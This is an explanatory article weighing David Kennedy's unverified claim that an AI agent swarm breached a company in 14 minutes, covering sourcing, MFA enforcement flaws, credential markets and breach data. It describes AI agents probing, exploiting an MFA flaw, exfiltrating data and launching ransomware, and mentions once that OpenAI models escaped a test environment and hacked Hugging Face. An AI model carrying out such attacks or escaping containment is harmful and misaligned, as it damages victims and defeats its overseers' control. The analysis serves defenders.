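# David Kennedy's claim that AI agents breached a company in 14 minutes

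## What David Kennedy said on CNN

On 19 November 2026 David Kennedy, an American security consultant and former hacker for the National Security Agency (NSA), told CNN that AI agents had broken into the systems of one of his clients. He said that the agents copied data out and encrypted the company's file system, that the whole attack took 14 minutes, and that the company did not notice for about four and a half hours. Kennedy did not name the company, and no one has published logs, files or other traces of the attack.

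Kennedy is therefore the only source for the claim. Julius Benedict Martin's article on the interview, *'Living on Borrowed Time'* (International Business Times UK, 2026), noted that no one had independently verified it. Bureau of AI's *AI agent swarm reportedly bypassed MFA*, an entry in a public register of AI incidents, repeats that caution and grades the evidence as press reporting only. The entry's only source is Martin's article, so it adds no independent evidence.

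### The attack in ordinary terms

Much of what Kennedy described is familiar crime. Ransomware is software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment for unlocking them. Attackers often copy the data first, which is called exfiltration. A company with good backups can restore its files without paying, but the attacker still has the copies and can demand more money by threatening to publish them.

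Getting in need not involve breaking anything. An attacker who holds valid credentials, meaning a real user's name and password, can log in at the front door, and the login looks much like the employee's own. Two-factor authentication exists to stop this. After the password it asks for a second proof of identity, such as a code from the employee's phone, so that a stolen password is not enough by itself. (The "MFA" in the register's title stands for multi-factor authentication, the general name for checks of this type.)

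The unusual part of Kennedy's claim is the use of AI agents. Criminals have automated parts of their work for decades, and without the agents he would be describing a very fast ransomware attack. An AI agent is a program in which an AI model pursues a goal by choosing a series of actions and carrying them out with software tools. An ordinary attack script follows steps that its author wrote in advance, whereas an agent chooses each step based on the result of the last one. CNN called what Kennedy described an agent swarm, which means many agents working on one task at the same time.

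Kennedy told the programme's host, Erin Burnett, that he was responding to a live breach. Incident responders contain, investigate and repair breaches, and they see the victim's machines and records first-hand. That puts Kennedy in a much better position to know what happened than the usual television expert, who comments from outside. But he was speaking before the investigation was over, and responders often revise their first findings.

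### The account in order

According to Kennedy, the attack began with more than 30 "types of agents" probing the customer's infrastructure at the same time to learn what was there and where it was weak. The agents logged in with real usernames and passwords, then got past the second check by exploiting a flaw in how the company's application handled two-factor authentication. They then took what Bureau of AI summarises as a substantial amount of data and launched ransomware, which encrypted the entire file system.

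None of this set off an alarm. No one learned of the intrusion until about four and a half hours later, when the company's systems began to produce errors and restart and staff noticed an outage. Kennedy added that his consulting firm, TrustedSec, does not monitor this client around the clock, which explains how the client's systems could stay encrypted for hours without the firm knowing. He also said the client had allowed him to describe the basics, which explains why he could discuss the breach on television and why he gave no more detail.

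Several phrases in this account are ambiguous, including "more than 30 types of agents". This could mean about thirty programs, each with its own job, or thirty kinds of program with many copies of each, which would be a far larger operation. The subheading in International Business Times UK changed the phrase to "more than 30 AI agents", which is a different count. No public information shows which number is right or how Kennedy's team arrived at it.

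It is also unclear exactly what the 14 minutes cover. "The sequence took just 14 minutes", Martin wrote, and the sequence he described starts with the probing. But the agents used passwords that somebody must have obtained beforehand, and Martin doesn't say how long that took. Nor is it clear whether the 14 minutes ended when the ransomware started or when it finished. The difference might be seconds on a small system, but it could be most of the 14 minutes on a large one.

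The phrase "entire file system" is ambiguous. Technically, a file system is the structure in which one machine or storage volume keeps its files, and a company of any size has many of them. If the attackers encrypted one shared central store, 14 minutes is fast but not hard to imagine. Encrypting every server and laptop in the business in that time would be a far bigger feat. Bureau of AI used the broader reading in its headline, which refers to the company's "systems", but the sentence it quotes from the article mentions only the file system.

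### Whose words these are

Most of the phrases now in circulation are Martin's paraphrases of the interview, not Kennedy's own words. The register entry lists eight facts, each with a line of source wording, and all eight lines come from the same article. The sentence about agents, "more than 30 types of agents simultaneously probed the customer's infrastructure", is the reporter's wording. It doesn't contain the word "AI", which does appear in the article's headline.

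This matters because "agent" has at least two other meanings in computer security. It can mean a small monitoring program that a company installs on its own machines, or a remote-control program that an intruder leaves behind. In another setting, a responder who spoke of thirty types of agents might not have meant AI. That is unlikely here, since Martin and CNN both understood Kennedy to mean AI agents, and CNN's word "swarm" doesn't fit the other meanings well. Still, the use of AI is what makes the claim news, and a paraphrase is a poor basis for deciding how firmly Kennedy asserted it. He may have said that his team had established the use of AI agents, or only that the attack looked like their work, and a summary can easily turn the second statement into the first.

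The best-known phrase from the broadcast, "Living on Borrowed Time," is a general warning rather than a description of the breach, and it doesn't support the 14-minute figure. Martin's headline credits it to a cybersecurity journalist, evidently Nicole Perlroth, formerly of the *New York Times*, who is named with Burnett and Kennedy in the description of the article's photograph. No one has reported that the journalist took part in the investigation.

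The recording is a more reliable source for Kennedy's exact words than CNN's written transcripts, which the network publishes quickly and may still correct.

### The date

ZeroHedge, a financial news blog, wrongly dated the interview to Friday. International Business Times UK published its article at 10:38 GMT on Friday 20 November, or 5:38 am in New York. A transcript from August of CNN's *Erin Burnett Outfront* (2026) gives the programme's airtime as 7 to 8 pm Eastern time, so Friday's edition began more than thirteen hours after the article was published.

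The interview aired on the evening of Thursday 19 November. The time of publication alone would allow any evening earlier in the week, but the article also reproduced a post from the programme's own account dated 20 November. Thursday's edition began at 7 pm in New York, which was midnight in London, so a British reader would see the later date on anything the programme posted about it during or after the broadcast. Bureau of AI dates both the broadcast and the post to the 20th, which is correct in London time.

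Kennedy called the breach live, which suggests that it was recent, but its date and time are not public.

### Who Kennedy is, and what he sells

Kennedy has spent most of his career in private security work. Binary Defense, one of the two companies he founded, describes him as a former NSA and Marine Corps security operator who set up the consulting firm TrustedSec in 2012 and Binary Defense in 2014. TrustedSec, in a press release that Content Engine republished, says he was a Marine Corps cyber intelligence analyst and an NSA hacker. Between that work and founding his companies, he was chief security officer of Diebold, which makes cash machines, according to *Dave Kennedy*, a profile on the website of the email security company Abnormal AI. He has testified before Congress and co-wrote a standard for penetration testing, which means breaking into a client's systems with permission to find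 weaknesses.

These biographies are promotional, but the career they describe is long and public. Kennedy's competence to judge a ransomware case comes from running companies that investigate such cases, which he has done since leaving the NSA. News outlets call him a "former NSA hacker", but that is the least informative part of his career, as he left that job before 2012.

The same companies give him a stake in how the public sees them. In May 2026 Kennedy became chief executive of Binary Defense, which sells managed detection and response, a service in which outside analysts monitor a client's systems around the clock. He took the post to lead the rollout of NightBeacon, the company's AI platform for detecting and investigating attacks. In the announcement, he said companies "cannot afford to operate at anything less than machine speed". Invictus Growth Partners, an investment firm, put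 $36 million into the business in 2022.

TrustedSec has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells incident response and digital forensics, and the press release carried by Content Engine, which announced a new head for that practice, warned of criminals using AI to scale up their attacks. OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network* describes a programme under which security firms build OpenAI's models into their products and services. TrustedSec has joined the programme and plans to use the models in its consulting.

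The story Kennedy told on CNN fits his business almost too well. He described AI attackers striking faster than people could react, at a company where nobody was watching, and Binary Defense sells AI-assisted monitoring that works at machine speed. Sceptics have good reason to notice this, but it is weaker evidence against him than it first appears, because an honest responder could have the same story as an exaggerating one. People who expect fast AI attacks go into the business of stopping them, and victims of fast attacks call them for help.

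His media commentary suggests the same. TrustedSec offers its staff to journalists as experts, and TrustedSec's *Stories and news appearances* lists the resulting coverage. Kennedy has discussed AI regulation on CNN, told Fox Business that AI is increasing offensive hacking capabilities at an unprecedented pace, and explained the communications failure that grounded flights at every US airport, one of the outages of November 2026. TrustedSec's *CNN* (2021) records an interview with Burnett in June 2021 about attacks on critical infrastructure. TrustedSec's *CNBC* (2026) records another with CNBC on 22 July 2026, after OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. So when he went on air in November, he had a settled view of where attacks were heading and had already commented on a documented case of AI agents breaking into a real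 company. That history made him quick to recognise another such case, but it could also have made him too quick to see one in ambiguous evidence.

TrustedSec does not seem to have promoted the interview much afterwards. In late November, the interview was missing from the latest entries on the firm's list, where the segment about the grounded flights was at the top. A marketing page is a haphazard record, so the omission is weak evidence either way.

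The risk to Kennedy's reputation is only a partial check on his claim. Inventing a breach would be reckless for the head of two security firms, since the client and his own staff could tell it was false. Exaggerating the details of a real breach would be less risky. The client is the outsider best placed to correct the number of agents or how long the breach took, but it could hardly do so publicly without revealing that it was the victim.

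### What he left out

Kennedy did not name the company or its sector. Consultants are normally expected to keep such details confidential, and a victim still repairing its systems has good reason to want that. Without these details, outsiders cannot look for evidence that matches his account, such as an outage on the right day or a notice to customers or regulators.

Kennedy did not identify the flaw in the two-factor check or the application that had it. If other companies run the same software, withholding those details until they can fix the flaw is the responsible course. If the company wrote the application itself, secrecy protects fewer people, but the flaw is also less of a threat to others.

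The amount of data stolen is unknown beyond Kennedy's description of it as "substantial". He may not have had a figure, because it takes longer to work out how much data was stolen than to detect the theft. He did not mention a ransom demand, and it is not publicly known whether the attackers made one, whether the company paid or whether it got its files back.

Nobody has reported who ran the agents, which AI model drove them or what software they used. Bureau of AI files the case under "People used AI as a tool", but this is the register's own classification, not a finding, and its article identifies no people or tool. Kennedy may have been withholding these facts, or his team may not have had them. It matters whether his team could name the model, because that would probably mean they had recovered something the agents left behind. Otherwise, they may have been inferring the use of AI from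 the speed and pattern of the attack.

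## The outages of November 2026 and how the story spread

Kennedy went on air on 19 November, at the end of a bad week for American computer systems. Microsoft services failed on the 12th, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped flights across the country on the 13th. Banks had widespread problems on the 16th, and the NSA's classified internal network went down on the 17th. Less than two hours before the programme began, news broke that the White House's top cyber official was leaving.

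Many people already suspected that hackers had caused the week's outages, so a story about AI agents wrecking a company's systems could easily sound to them like the explanation for all of them.

### What officials said about the causes

The halt to flights, known as a ground stop, lasted more than four hours, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. The government explained the cause in stages. On the Friday night Sean Duffy, the transportation secretary, blamed overloaded old technology, according to ABC News' *FAA ground stop live updates* (2026). By Saturday he was blaming a faulty router during routine maintenance, as Boggs reported in *What caused the FAA ground stop?* (2026). On Sunday he blamed a contractor's work on old copper wires, according to Berger's *Duffy says work by a contractor to upgrade old copper wires* (2026).

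These versions may all describe one failure. According to an Associated Press report carried by KSL, *Takeaways from Mullin's testimony on cyber outages, the Texas-LSU flight and immigration*, the administration blamed newly installed routers that flooded the FAA's telecommunications system with data. A contractor replacing old wiring could well have installed those routers, and the older equipment could then have failed under the traffic. But the public heard a new cause each day. Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, had also suggested on television, citing unnamed technology executives, that AI might have been responsible. Matishak (2026) judged in *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech* that the shifting explanations had undercut the administration's efforts to reassure people.

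The other organisations gave brief, ordinary explanations. Microsoft blamed a technical defect, JPMorgan Chase cited software bugs, and the NSA said routine maintenance had degraded some of its networks.

On 18 November Mullin appeared before the House Homeland Security Committee with Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Christopher Raia, the deputy director of the FBI. All three denied that the outages were a cyberattack. Clayton called them "separate service outages associated with maintenance and technical changes". Raia said the FBI's cyber teams had worked on the cases from the first day and had found no sign of malicious activity in any of them. Mullin said he was "98 percent confident" that foreign adversaries had nothing to do with the outages.

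Clayton gave the fullest explanation of why so much had broken at once. He told the committee that advances in computing were leading organisations to install upgrades and patches (software updates that repair flaws) more often, and that mixing old and new equipment on one network made upgrades difficult. Later, on Sunday 22 November, he said such disruptions would continue because of updates to AI models and computing, according to *Clayton says public should expect tech disruptions amid upgrades but remain 'resilient'* (Parks, 2026).

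Democratic members of Congress also said the failures did not look like cyberattacks, even though their party had just won the midterm elections and was attacking the administration over its handling of the outages, according to Inquisitr's *Sean Cairncross exits cyber director role* (2026). Their agreement is better evidence than the officials' denials, which would not settle the matter alone because officials have an obvious motive to calm the public.

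Critics mainly doubted the government's competence. Democrats warned that American cyber defences were falling behind AI-assisted threats. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect such systems, had been without a Senate-confirmed head since early 2025 and had lost staff to cuts. Members of both parties also remained suspicious of the timing, and Mullin did little to reassure them when he told lawmakers that he had "absolutely not" seen outages come so close together before.

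The FBI had also issued a notice on 13 November, the day of the ground stop, about ARTEX, a hacking framework, or package of software for carrying out break-ins. The shared date is not evidence that ARTEX was linked to the ground stop, and five days later Raia told Congress that the bureau had found no malicious activity behind the outages. The notice can't be connected to the attack on Kennedy's client either, because nobody has reported what software the attackers used.

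### Perlroth's explanation

Nicole Perlroth, a former *New York Times* reporter, posted the most widely read explanation on X on Tuesday 17 November. Her thread drew more than a million views, according to Raw Story's *Cyber expert's ominous 'world is ending' answer on outages spooks Washington* (2026). Three days later, her "borrowed time" warning became a headline.

Perlroth accepted that most of the trouble came from "screwy updates", which she attributed to rushed fixes. She wrote that people using AI were finding software flaws at three times the previous year's pace, and that the average time before attackers exploited a flaw had fallen to minus seven days, meaning that they typically used it before its maker had released a fix. Organisations therefore have less time to test fixes before installing them, and some of the fixes break other things.

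That night she pointed to a *Washington Sun* report as confirmation. Its three anonymous sources said that Wall Street executives and the NSA had given members of Congress a similar explanation, that the outages came from attempts to close gaps AI models had found. A congressional official told the paper that organisations were pushing through more patches at once than the system was designed for.

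Her explanation is plausible for the banks and the NSA, because the *Washington Sun*'s sources were describing what those institutions had said in private. It fits the ground stop less well, because replacing old copper wire is a long-planned modernisation job and nothing public suggests that anyone rushed it because an AI model had found a flaw. None of the public statements by Microsoft, JPMorgan or the NSA that Raw Story collected mentioned AI.

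The "borrowed time" warning fits this argument. Perlroth based her case on the state of software in general and ended her thread by calling the outages "just the opening chapter". International Business Times UK wrote in its headline that a journalist "Warns After AI Agents Breach Company Systems", which made it seem that she was reacting to the breach, but she had published her argument two days before the interview.

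### The departure of Sean Cairncross

Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, advised the president on cybersecurity and coordinated federal policy on it. At 5:12 pm Washington time on 19 November, Isenstadt and Curi (2026) broke the news in *Scoop* that he was leaving. Two sources told them that he did not want to serve another two years and was leaving in time for the Senate to confirm a successor before Democrats took control in January. They described the parting as amicable.

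Other officials soon contradicted this. Two told Axios, which had broken the story, that Stephen Miller, the president's chief of staff, had pushed Cairncross out. A White House official told The Hill that the administration had let him go and that Trump thought he lacked the right credentials. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, took over on an acting basis.

Officials explained Cairncross's exit by citing his credentials, his wishes and the Senate calendar. None of them mentioned Kennedy's client, and news of the exit broke before Kennedy's CNN interview aired. But news reports mentioned the exit alongside the outages, and anyone watching CNN that evening could have connected Kennedy's story to both.

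### Kennedy's client and the outages

Kennedy spoke publicly about both the ground stop and his client's breach, which made them easy to confuse. He commented on the ground stop as an outside expert, but he was investigating the breach himself. Nobody has reported that he or TrustedSec worked on any of the four outages.

No public evidence connects the breach with the outages, though the two stories share some vocabulary. Kennedy said his client's staff noticed an outage after systems produced errors and restarted. Sources told CBS News that in the FAA's failure, a network update led to a reboot, a crash and an outage (*FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights*, 2026). Computers often restart when something has gone badly wrong, whether the cause is ransomware or a bad update.

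AI also plays a different role in each story. Perlroth argued that AI helps people find flaws, and that the rush to fix them breaks things. Kennedy said that attackers had used AI agents to break in. Clayton testified that malicious actors were using the new technology to scan systems for weaknesses. That makes the first step in Kennedy's account, the probing, more believable in general, but Clayton was not talking about this company.

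For the same reason, the officials' denials are not evidence against Kennedy's claim. The officials were answering questions about four well-known failures, and their answers could all be true even if a ransomware attack hit one private company that same week.

### From the broadcast to the register

Most of the claim's early audience saw it in CNN's clip. Digg, a site that tracks popular links, counted about 870,000 combined views within a day. That total can include the same person more than once, and it measures only how much attention the claim got.

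Martin's article for International Business Times UK appeared the morning after the broadcast. ZeroHedge also carried the story but gave the wrong day for the interview. Bureau of AI added the story to its register on 27 November, eight days after the broadcast.

The original wording was "over 30 different types of agents". The body of Martin's article kept that meaning, but the subheading changed it to "more than 30 AI agents".

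That subheading also makes a second, less obvious change. In the article, the thirty types probe the company's infrastructure, but in the subheading the thirty agents "exploited an application flaw". Probing a network with many programs at once is ordinary because the work divides easily, whereas exploiting a single flaw might take only one program. The subheading therefore describes a stranger and more impressive attack than the article does.

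Bureau of AI went back to "types" but added "AI", writing "more than 30 types of AI agents". The addition is probably right, since the article is about AI agents, but the line the entry quotes in support doesn't include it.

People also stated the claim with more certainty as it spread. Martin's headline states as fact that AI agents breached a company, and only the subheading adds that nobody has verified it. People who share an article often pass on just the headline. Bureau of AI was more careful and put "reportedly" in its title.

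The register's classification is harder to defend. Bureau of AI gave the case a severity of four out of five and filed it as an "incident", which it defines as an event in which an AI system led to actual harm. That definition requires that the breach happened and that AI helped to cause it, and the register's only evidence for either is one article about one interview. The entry does call the account unverified, but anyone who counts the register's serious incidents, or sorts them by severity, will get this case alongside properly documented ones and may never read the caveat.

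Bureau of AI finds cases through news feeds and automatically checks its summaries against their sources before publishing them. Such a check can catch a summary that departs from Martin's article, but not a mistake that Martin or Kennedy made, because it compares the summary only with the article.

### Why several reports count as one source

By the end of November, a person searching for the claim could find a CNN clip, a news article, a blog post and a register entry. All four took the 14-minute figure from Kennedy, directly or at second hand, and would have repeated it even if he was mistaken, so together they make the event look better attested than it is.

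A new report should raise confidence in a claim only if the report was more likely to appear if the claim were true than if it were false. ZeroHedge and Bureau of AI had no access to the company's systems or to Kennedy's investigation, so they would have published the same thing in either case. Their reports therefore give no more reason to believe him than the interview alone does. Martin's article is useful evidence of what Kennedy said on air.

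The coverage of Cairncross's departure drew on separate sources. Several outlets followed Axios, and the *New York Post* just cited it, but The Hill found its own White House official and the White House confirmed the departure. The accounts disagreed about why he left, which is a good sign that reporters had spoken to different people.

Apart from copying errors, all coverage of Kennedy's client gives the same figures for how long the attack took and how long it went unnoticed. A second source would need independent knowledge of the breach, such as the company itself, another investigator or a regulator the company had notified. No such source has spoken publicly.

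## Stolen passwords and the flaw in two-factor authentication

Kennedy's account has no second source, so the best available test is to compare each stage with attacks that investigators have documented. In the first stage he describes, the attackers logged in with real passwords and got past two-factor authentication.

### How the second check works

After entering a password, the user completes a quick second check, usually by typing a six-digit code from a phone app or touching a small hardware key.

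The service compares the password with its own record. If they match, it should still give no access until it has checked the second proof. With a phone app, the phone and the service share a secret, and each calculates a code from that secret and the current time. The service then checks that the two codes match. A hardware key instead signs a fresh challenge from the service with a private key that never leaves the device. Once both proofs have passed, the service opens a session by giving the browser a long random string called a session token. The browser sends this token with every later request, so people don't have to log in again for each page.

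Companies often buy the system that checks the second proof from a specialist vendor. The application the employee wants to reach is usually separate, and it has to wait for the result of the check and refuse entry if the check fails. If the application's developers got that step wrong, a thief with a password will get in even if the vendor's product works perfectly.

### What "bypassed" can mean

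International Business Times UK summarised the attack as one that "bypassed two-factor authentication". That phrase fits at least three different failures.

Sometimes an attacker can forge or predict the second proof because the factor itself is flawed. This is the most alarming case because it threatens every customer of the product at once. In 2011, intruders stole data about SecurID, a code-generating token made by the security company RSA, which later offered to replace customers' tokens.

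Far more often, attackers trick someone into giving the proof away. The victim types the code into a fake login page, reads it out to a caller or approves a notification they didn't ask for. Attackers can also deceive someone other than the account's owner. *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the annual report of Mandiant, an incident response firm owned by Google, describes criminals who phoned company help desks, posed as employees and asked for those employees' passwords and two-factor settings to be changed. Voice phishing, which means deceiving people by phone, was the second most common way into the organisations whose breaches Mandiant investigated in 2025, accounting for 11% of cases.

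The remaining possibility is that the application grants access without properly requiring the second factor, even though the factor itself is sound and nobody has fooled the user. The fix is to correct the mistake in that one piece of software.

Kennedy's account suggests that the application did not enforce its two-factor check. In a sentence quoted by Bureau of AI, Martin describes the problem as "a flaw in the way the company's application handled two-factor authentication", which does not suggest a forged code or a deceived employee. But this is Martin's paraphrase, and it is imprecise. The flaw could have been a programming error or a bad setting, and the company could have written the application or bought it.

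Attackers can also skip the login by stealing a session token after the real user has passed both checks. These thefts are common enough to appear in headlines about "bypassing" two-factor authentication, but they don't match Kennedy's description, in which the attackers logged in with passwords and then faced the second check.

### Walsh's challenge

Paul Walsh, a public critic of Kennedy's account, asked which product the attackers had breached and where the technical evidence was.

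If the application failed to enforce the two-factor check, the attackers need not have breached any authentication product, and Kennedy could truthfully have no vendor to name. His failure to name one therefore doesn't undermine his account. It is still reasonable to ask which product was involved, because the faulty application might itself be a commercial product with other customers.

The request for evidence is harder to answer. If the application failed to enforce the second check, its login records should show that it accepted a password and opened a session without a valid second proof. Kennedy's team would need to have seen records like these, or the faulty code, to know that the application was at fault and not a deceived employee. He could say which of these his team saw without naming the client or detailing the flaw. No public reply from him to Walsh has surfaced. Confidentiality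 would explain why he hasn't discussed the product, but it is a weaker reason for not saying what kind of evidence his team had.

Walsh's distinction also shows that Bureau of AI's register entry overstates the risk when it warns that any organisation relying on two-factor authentication as its last line of defence "could be attacked the same way". A flaw in one application endangers only the organisations that run that application or have made a similar mistake in their own. The warning would hold if the attackers had broken a widely used second factor. The entry gives better practical advice when it tells companies to test whether their applications enforce two-factor authentication, not just whether it is switched on.

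### The trade in stolen passwords

Kennedy also said that some criminal groups steal and sell credentials, while others use them in attacks. This part of his account is well documented.

Much of the harvesting relies on infostealers, malicious programs that copy saved passwords and session tokens from an infected computer. Thieves also collect logins from leaked databases and from code that developers have published with passwords still in it. IBTimes UK's *Changing Your Password May Not Save Your Gmail* (2026) reported at the end of November on a publicly exposed database of nearly two billion credential records, including Gmail logins and session tokens. It is hard to tell from the record count how many of the logins still work, since such collections tend to contain duplicates and old passwords, but an attacker needs only one working login.

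Specialists called initial access brokers turn this raw material into access that a ransomware group can use. According to Mandiant, their advertisements list the target company's revenue, industry and country, and the type of access for sale. Some brokers sell only credentials, while others sell access to a machine they have already infected. Buyers advertise too, listing the kinds of company they want and typically offering the broker 20% to 50% of the profits. Some buyers refuse access to hospitals or government bodies, possibly because those victims attract too much attention.

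The two jobs can be loosely connected. In one of Mandiant's cases, a broker infected an employee's computer through a fake software download and passed the access to a ransomware group, which stole customer data and encrypted the company's systems. While Mandiant was still helping the company recover, the same broker got in again through an unrelated download and gave the access to a different criminal group. The company's security team, by then on alert, removed the second group within two hours.

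Mandiant found this division of labour in 9% of the incidents it investigated in 2025, up from 4% in 2022. The median time between the broker's first access and the second group's arrival fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, which is too short to negotiate a sale. In many of these cases, the broker had agreed beforehand to deliver the other group's malware, and software delivered it automatically as soon as the infection succeeded.

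Nobody has reported whether the people who attacked Kennedy's client bought the passwords they used. If they did, someone else could have stolen them weeks or months earlier.

### How often breaches begin with a login

Two large annual reports measure how often attackers start with somebody's real password.

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) draws on the larger sample. Verizon, the American telecoms company, combined data from almost a hundred contributors, including incident response firms, police forces and insurers. The report covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries over roughly the year to autumn 2025. Its analysis of how attackers first got in uses 19,905 breaches and excludes those caused by employees' mistakes or misuse of their own access. Attackers first got in by abusing credentials in 13% of these breaches and by exploiting software flaws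 in 31%.

Stolen credentials lost the top position for the first time in the report's 19 years. Part of the fall from 22% the previous year comes from a change in counting. According to TechTarget's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*, Verizon created a separate category for pretexting, in which an attacker invents a story to win someone's trust. Descope, a company that sells login software, puts the figure at 16% under the old method.

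Mandiant's figures come only from its own investigations, which took more than 500,000 hours in 2025. Its clients are organisations that called in a specialist, so they are not a fair sample of all victims, but its staff examined the evidence themselves. Of the cases where they could identify how the attackers got in, 9% began with stolen credentials, down from 16% in 2024, and 32% with software flaws. The share for stolen credentials was higher in attacks on cloud systems (16%) and among victims in the Asia-Pacific region, including Japan (23%).

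Mandiant reported that 10% of cases of ransomware, the crime Kennedy described, began with stolen credentials. Another 20% began with brute force, in which attackers try many passwords until one works. In about 30% of cases, then, attackers got in with a real password that had been stolen or guessed. The most common single starting point, also at 30%, was access that another criminal group had already gained.

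These figures cover only the first step of a breach. Intruders often steal passwords once they are inside and use them to go further. Credential abuse occurred at some stage in 39% of the breaches Verizon studied, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR*.

Verizon also found that 73% of ransomware victims had suffered an infostealer infection or credential leak in the year before the attack, according to SpyCloud, which sells monitoring for stolen credentials. For half of those victims, the leak came within 95 days of the attack, a finding that Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) also reports. Some of these leaks surely led to attacks. But SpyCloud also reports that small organisations in the data had a median of seven leaks a year, or about one every seven weeks, so chance alone would often put a leak within 95 days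 of an attack. These figures show that criminals can easily obtain company passwords, but not how often they used them to get in.

The full title of a podcast episode, *AI Ran Its Own Hack, Fairlife Milk Halted*, gives a much higher figure, claiming that 79% of ransomware starts with a login. The episode discusses a 2026 survey by the security company Sophos, and its description adds that 97% of victims whose attack began with stolen credentials already had multi-factor authentication turned on. The presenters conclude that attackers are getting past it. They may be right, but a company can turn on multi-factor authentication for most of its systems and still leave one without it. The 97% is also hard to interpret without the equivalent figure for companies that escaped attack, which may be nearly as high. And it doesn't separate cases where attackers broke the second factor, tricked a user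 or found the check unenforced.

The first step in Kennedy's account is therefore ordinary, though not the most typical. Mandiant would probably classify his case as stolen credentials, which usually means that the first sign of the attacker is a login with a real password. It counts a case as an exploit only if the flaw is listed in the main public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and a mistake in a company's own application usually isn't. The published statistics could therefore include many cases like his, in which a check after the login wasn't enforced, but nobody could identify them.

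### What the official guidance would fix

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for the US government, revised its *Digital Identity Guidelines* in 2025. Federal agencies must follow them, and many private companies do too. NIST tells services to reject passwords that appear on lists of common or compromised ones, and to force a change when there is evidence of theft, but it advises against scheduled password changes. For logins that need two factors, services must offer at least one phishing-resistant method, and at the highest security level they must require one.

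A phishing-resistant method ties the second proof to the real website's address. Hardware keys do this, as do passkeys, which store a similar private key on a phone or computer. If a user lands on a fake site, the device will not produce a proof that works on the real one. In a 2022 fact sheet, *Implementing Phishing-Resistant MFA*, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) urged all organisations to adopt such methods. For those that can't do so yet, it recommended number matching, in which the user types a number from the login screen into the phone app. This makes it harder to approve a stranger's login by accident.

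Nearly all of this advice aims to protect users from being tricked, and it also steers organisations away from weaker factors such as codes sent by text message. The advice is sensible because deception is so common, but following it would not have fixed the flaw Kennedy described. An application that doesn't enforce the second proof of identity won't enforce a passkey either. Such an application would not meet NIST's requirements for a two-factor login, but its owner would have to test it to find out. NIST's guidance on secure software development is more relevant, because it calls for software makers to review and test their code for security flaws before release.

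The guidance could still have helped at the step before. If a company replaces passwords with passkeys altogether, thieves have no passwords to steal. But many companies keep passwords as a fallback, and thieves can still steal and use those.

Weak enforcement is common enough to make Kennedy's account believable. Verizon found that only 23% of suppliers with missing or badly secured multi-factor authentication on their cloud accounts had fully fixed the problem. Those were mostly gaps in how companies had set up their accounts, which is not quite what Kennedy described, but the outcome is similar because some systems lack the second check that the company believes it has.

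### Which steps would need AI

Most of this stage would not need AI. Criminals were stealing and selling passwords long before AI agents existed, and the 22-second hand-overs show how far they have automated the business with ordinary software. A simple script can try a list of stolen passwords, and a script can usually exploit a known flaw in an application.

Finding the flaw is different because each application handles logins in its own way, so somebody has to notice how this one behaves and work out where it goes wrong. Human testers, including those at Kennedy's own firm, do this for a living. AI models can do it too, but the annual reports contain little evidence that criminals were using them this way in 2025. Verizon found that attackers mostly used AI for well-known techniques, and that less than 2.5% of the AI-assisted malware it observed involved uncommon ones. Mandiant did not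 consider 2025 the year when breaches resulted directly from AI. Both sets of data end before 2026, and Verizon noted early signs this year that AI was getting better at finding flaws and turning them into attacks.

The case for AI at this stage therefore depends on when the attackers found the flaw. Martin writes of "identifying a flaw", which suggests that the agents discovered it during the attack. If they did, and still stole the data and started the encryption within 14 minutes, a human is unlikely to have carried out the attack by hand. But if someone had found the flaw beforehand, or bought the information along with the passwords, a conventional script could have done everything up to this point.

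## How investigators tell AI agents from scripts and people

A conventional script could have done much of what Kennedy described, so the claim that AI agents did it needs separate evidence. So far, the only such evidence made public is his mention of more than thirty types of agents.

### What thirty types of agents could mean

Changing an AI agent's instructions is enough to make a different type of agent. An attacker could run one model as a scout, a password tester and a file sorter by giving each copy a different job. If the thirty types differed only in their instructions, one person could write them all in an afternoon.

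Agents are also hard for the victim to count. A company's logs record logins, web requests and commands, usually with the network address each came from, but not how many programs sent them. Counting addresses doesn't give the number of programs, because one program can use many addresses or share an address with others. Web logs also contain a label, confusingly called a user agent, that a browser or other program sends to identify itself, but even a simple script can send a different label with every request.

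Investigators can sort the activity into groups that behave alike, and they might reasonably call thirty such groups thirty types. But one program can produce several patterns of behaviour, so to count the agents, Kennedy's team would need evidence from the attackers' side, such as a file listing each agent's role.

CNN's word "swarm" is just as vague, because it could describe agents that share what they find or agents that work separately. Journalists were using it for AI systems before Kennedy's interview, as in Deutscher's *Researchers link more cyberattacks to OpenAI agent swarm* (2026). Investigators could recognize sharing in a victim's logs if one agent acted on something that only another had discovered.

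### Why speed and parallel work prove little

Conventional software has always been good at doing many things quickly. Microsoft's *The Gentlemen ransomware* (2026) describes a program that tries several ways of spreading through a network simultaneously. Its developers wrote those methods in advance, and it needs no AI model to run them. An investigator who saw only many machines under attack at once by different means could easily mistake the program for a team of AI agents.

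Speed does count against one explanation, which is a person typing each command. It does nothing to separate an AI agent from a script.

Marius Baciu, a researcher at the security firm Bitdefender, distinguishes three kinds of AI attack in *3AM Hits European Schools*. In an AI-generated attack, a model writes the malicious software. In an AI-assisted attack, human engineers build the tools and use AI to work faster. In an AI-operated attack, the model runs the break-in itself by choosing commands, reading the results and adjusting. Kennedy claims the attack on his client was AI-operated. Much of the evidence people offer for AI involvement would fit the other two kinds equally well.

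### Traces that bear on the question

Comments in an attacker's code are one of the easiest signs of AI to spot. AI models tend to explain what each piece of code is for, even when the code will run only once. But while comments like these suggest that an AI wrote the code, a person may have run it.

People write comments in scripts too. IntelFusions' *Ransomware affiliate robbed victims and his own gang too* (2026) reports on a criminal calling himself Azazel, whose server the security firm CloudSEK found open on the internet. CloudSEK took the fluent Russian comments in the scripts on it as a sign that Azazel spoke the language. Models also write fluent Russian, so comments alone are weak evidence of whether a person or a model wrote a script. Their content is more useful, especially if they give reasons for decisions that depend on what the attacker has just found.

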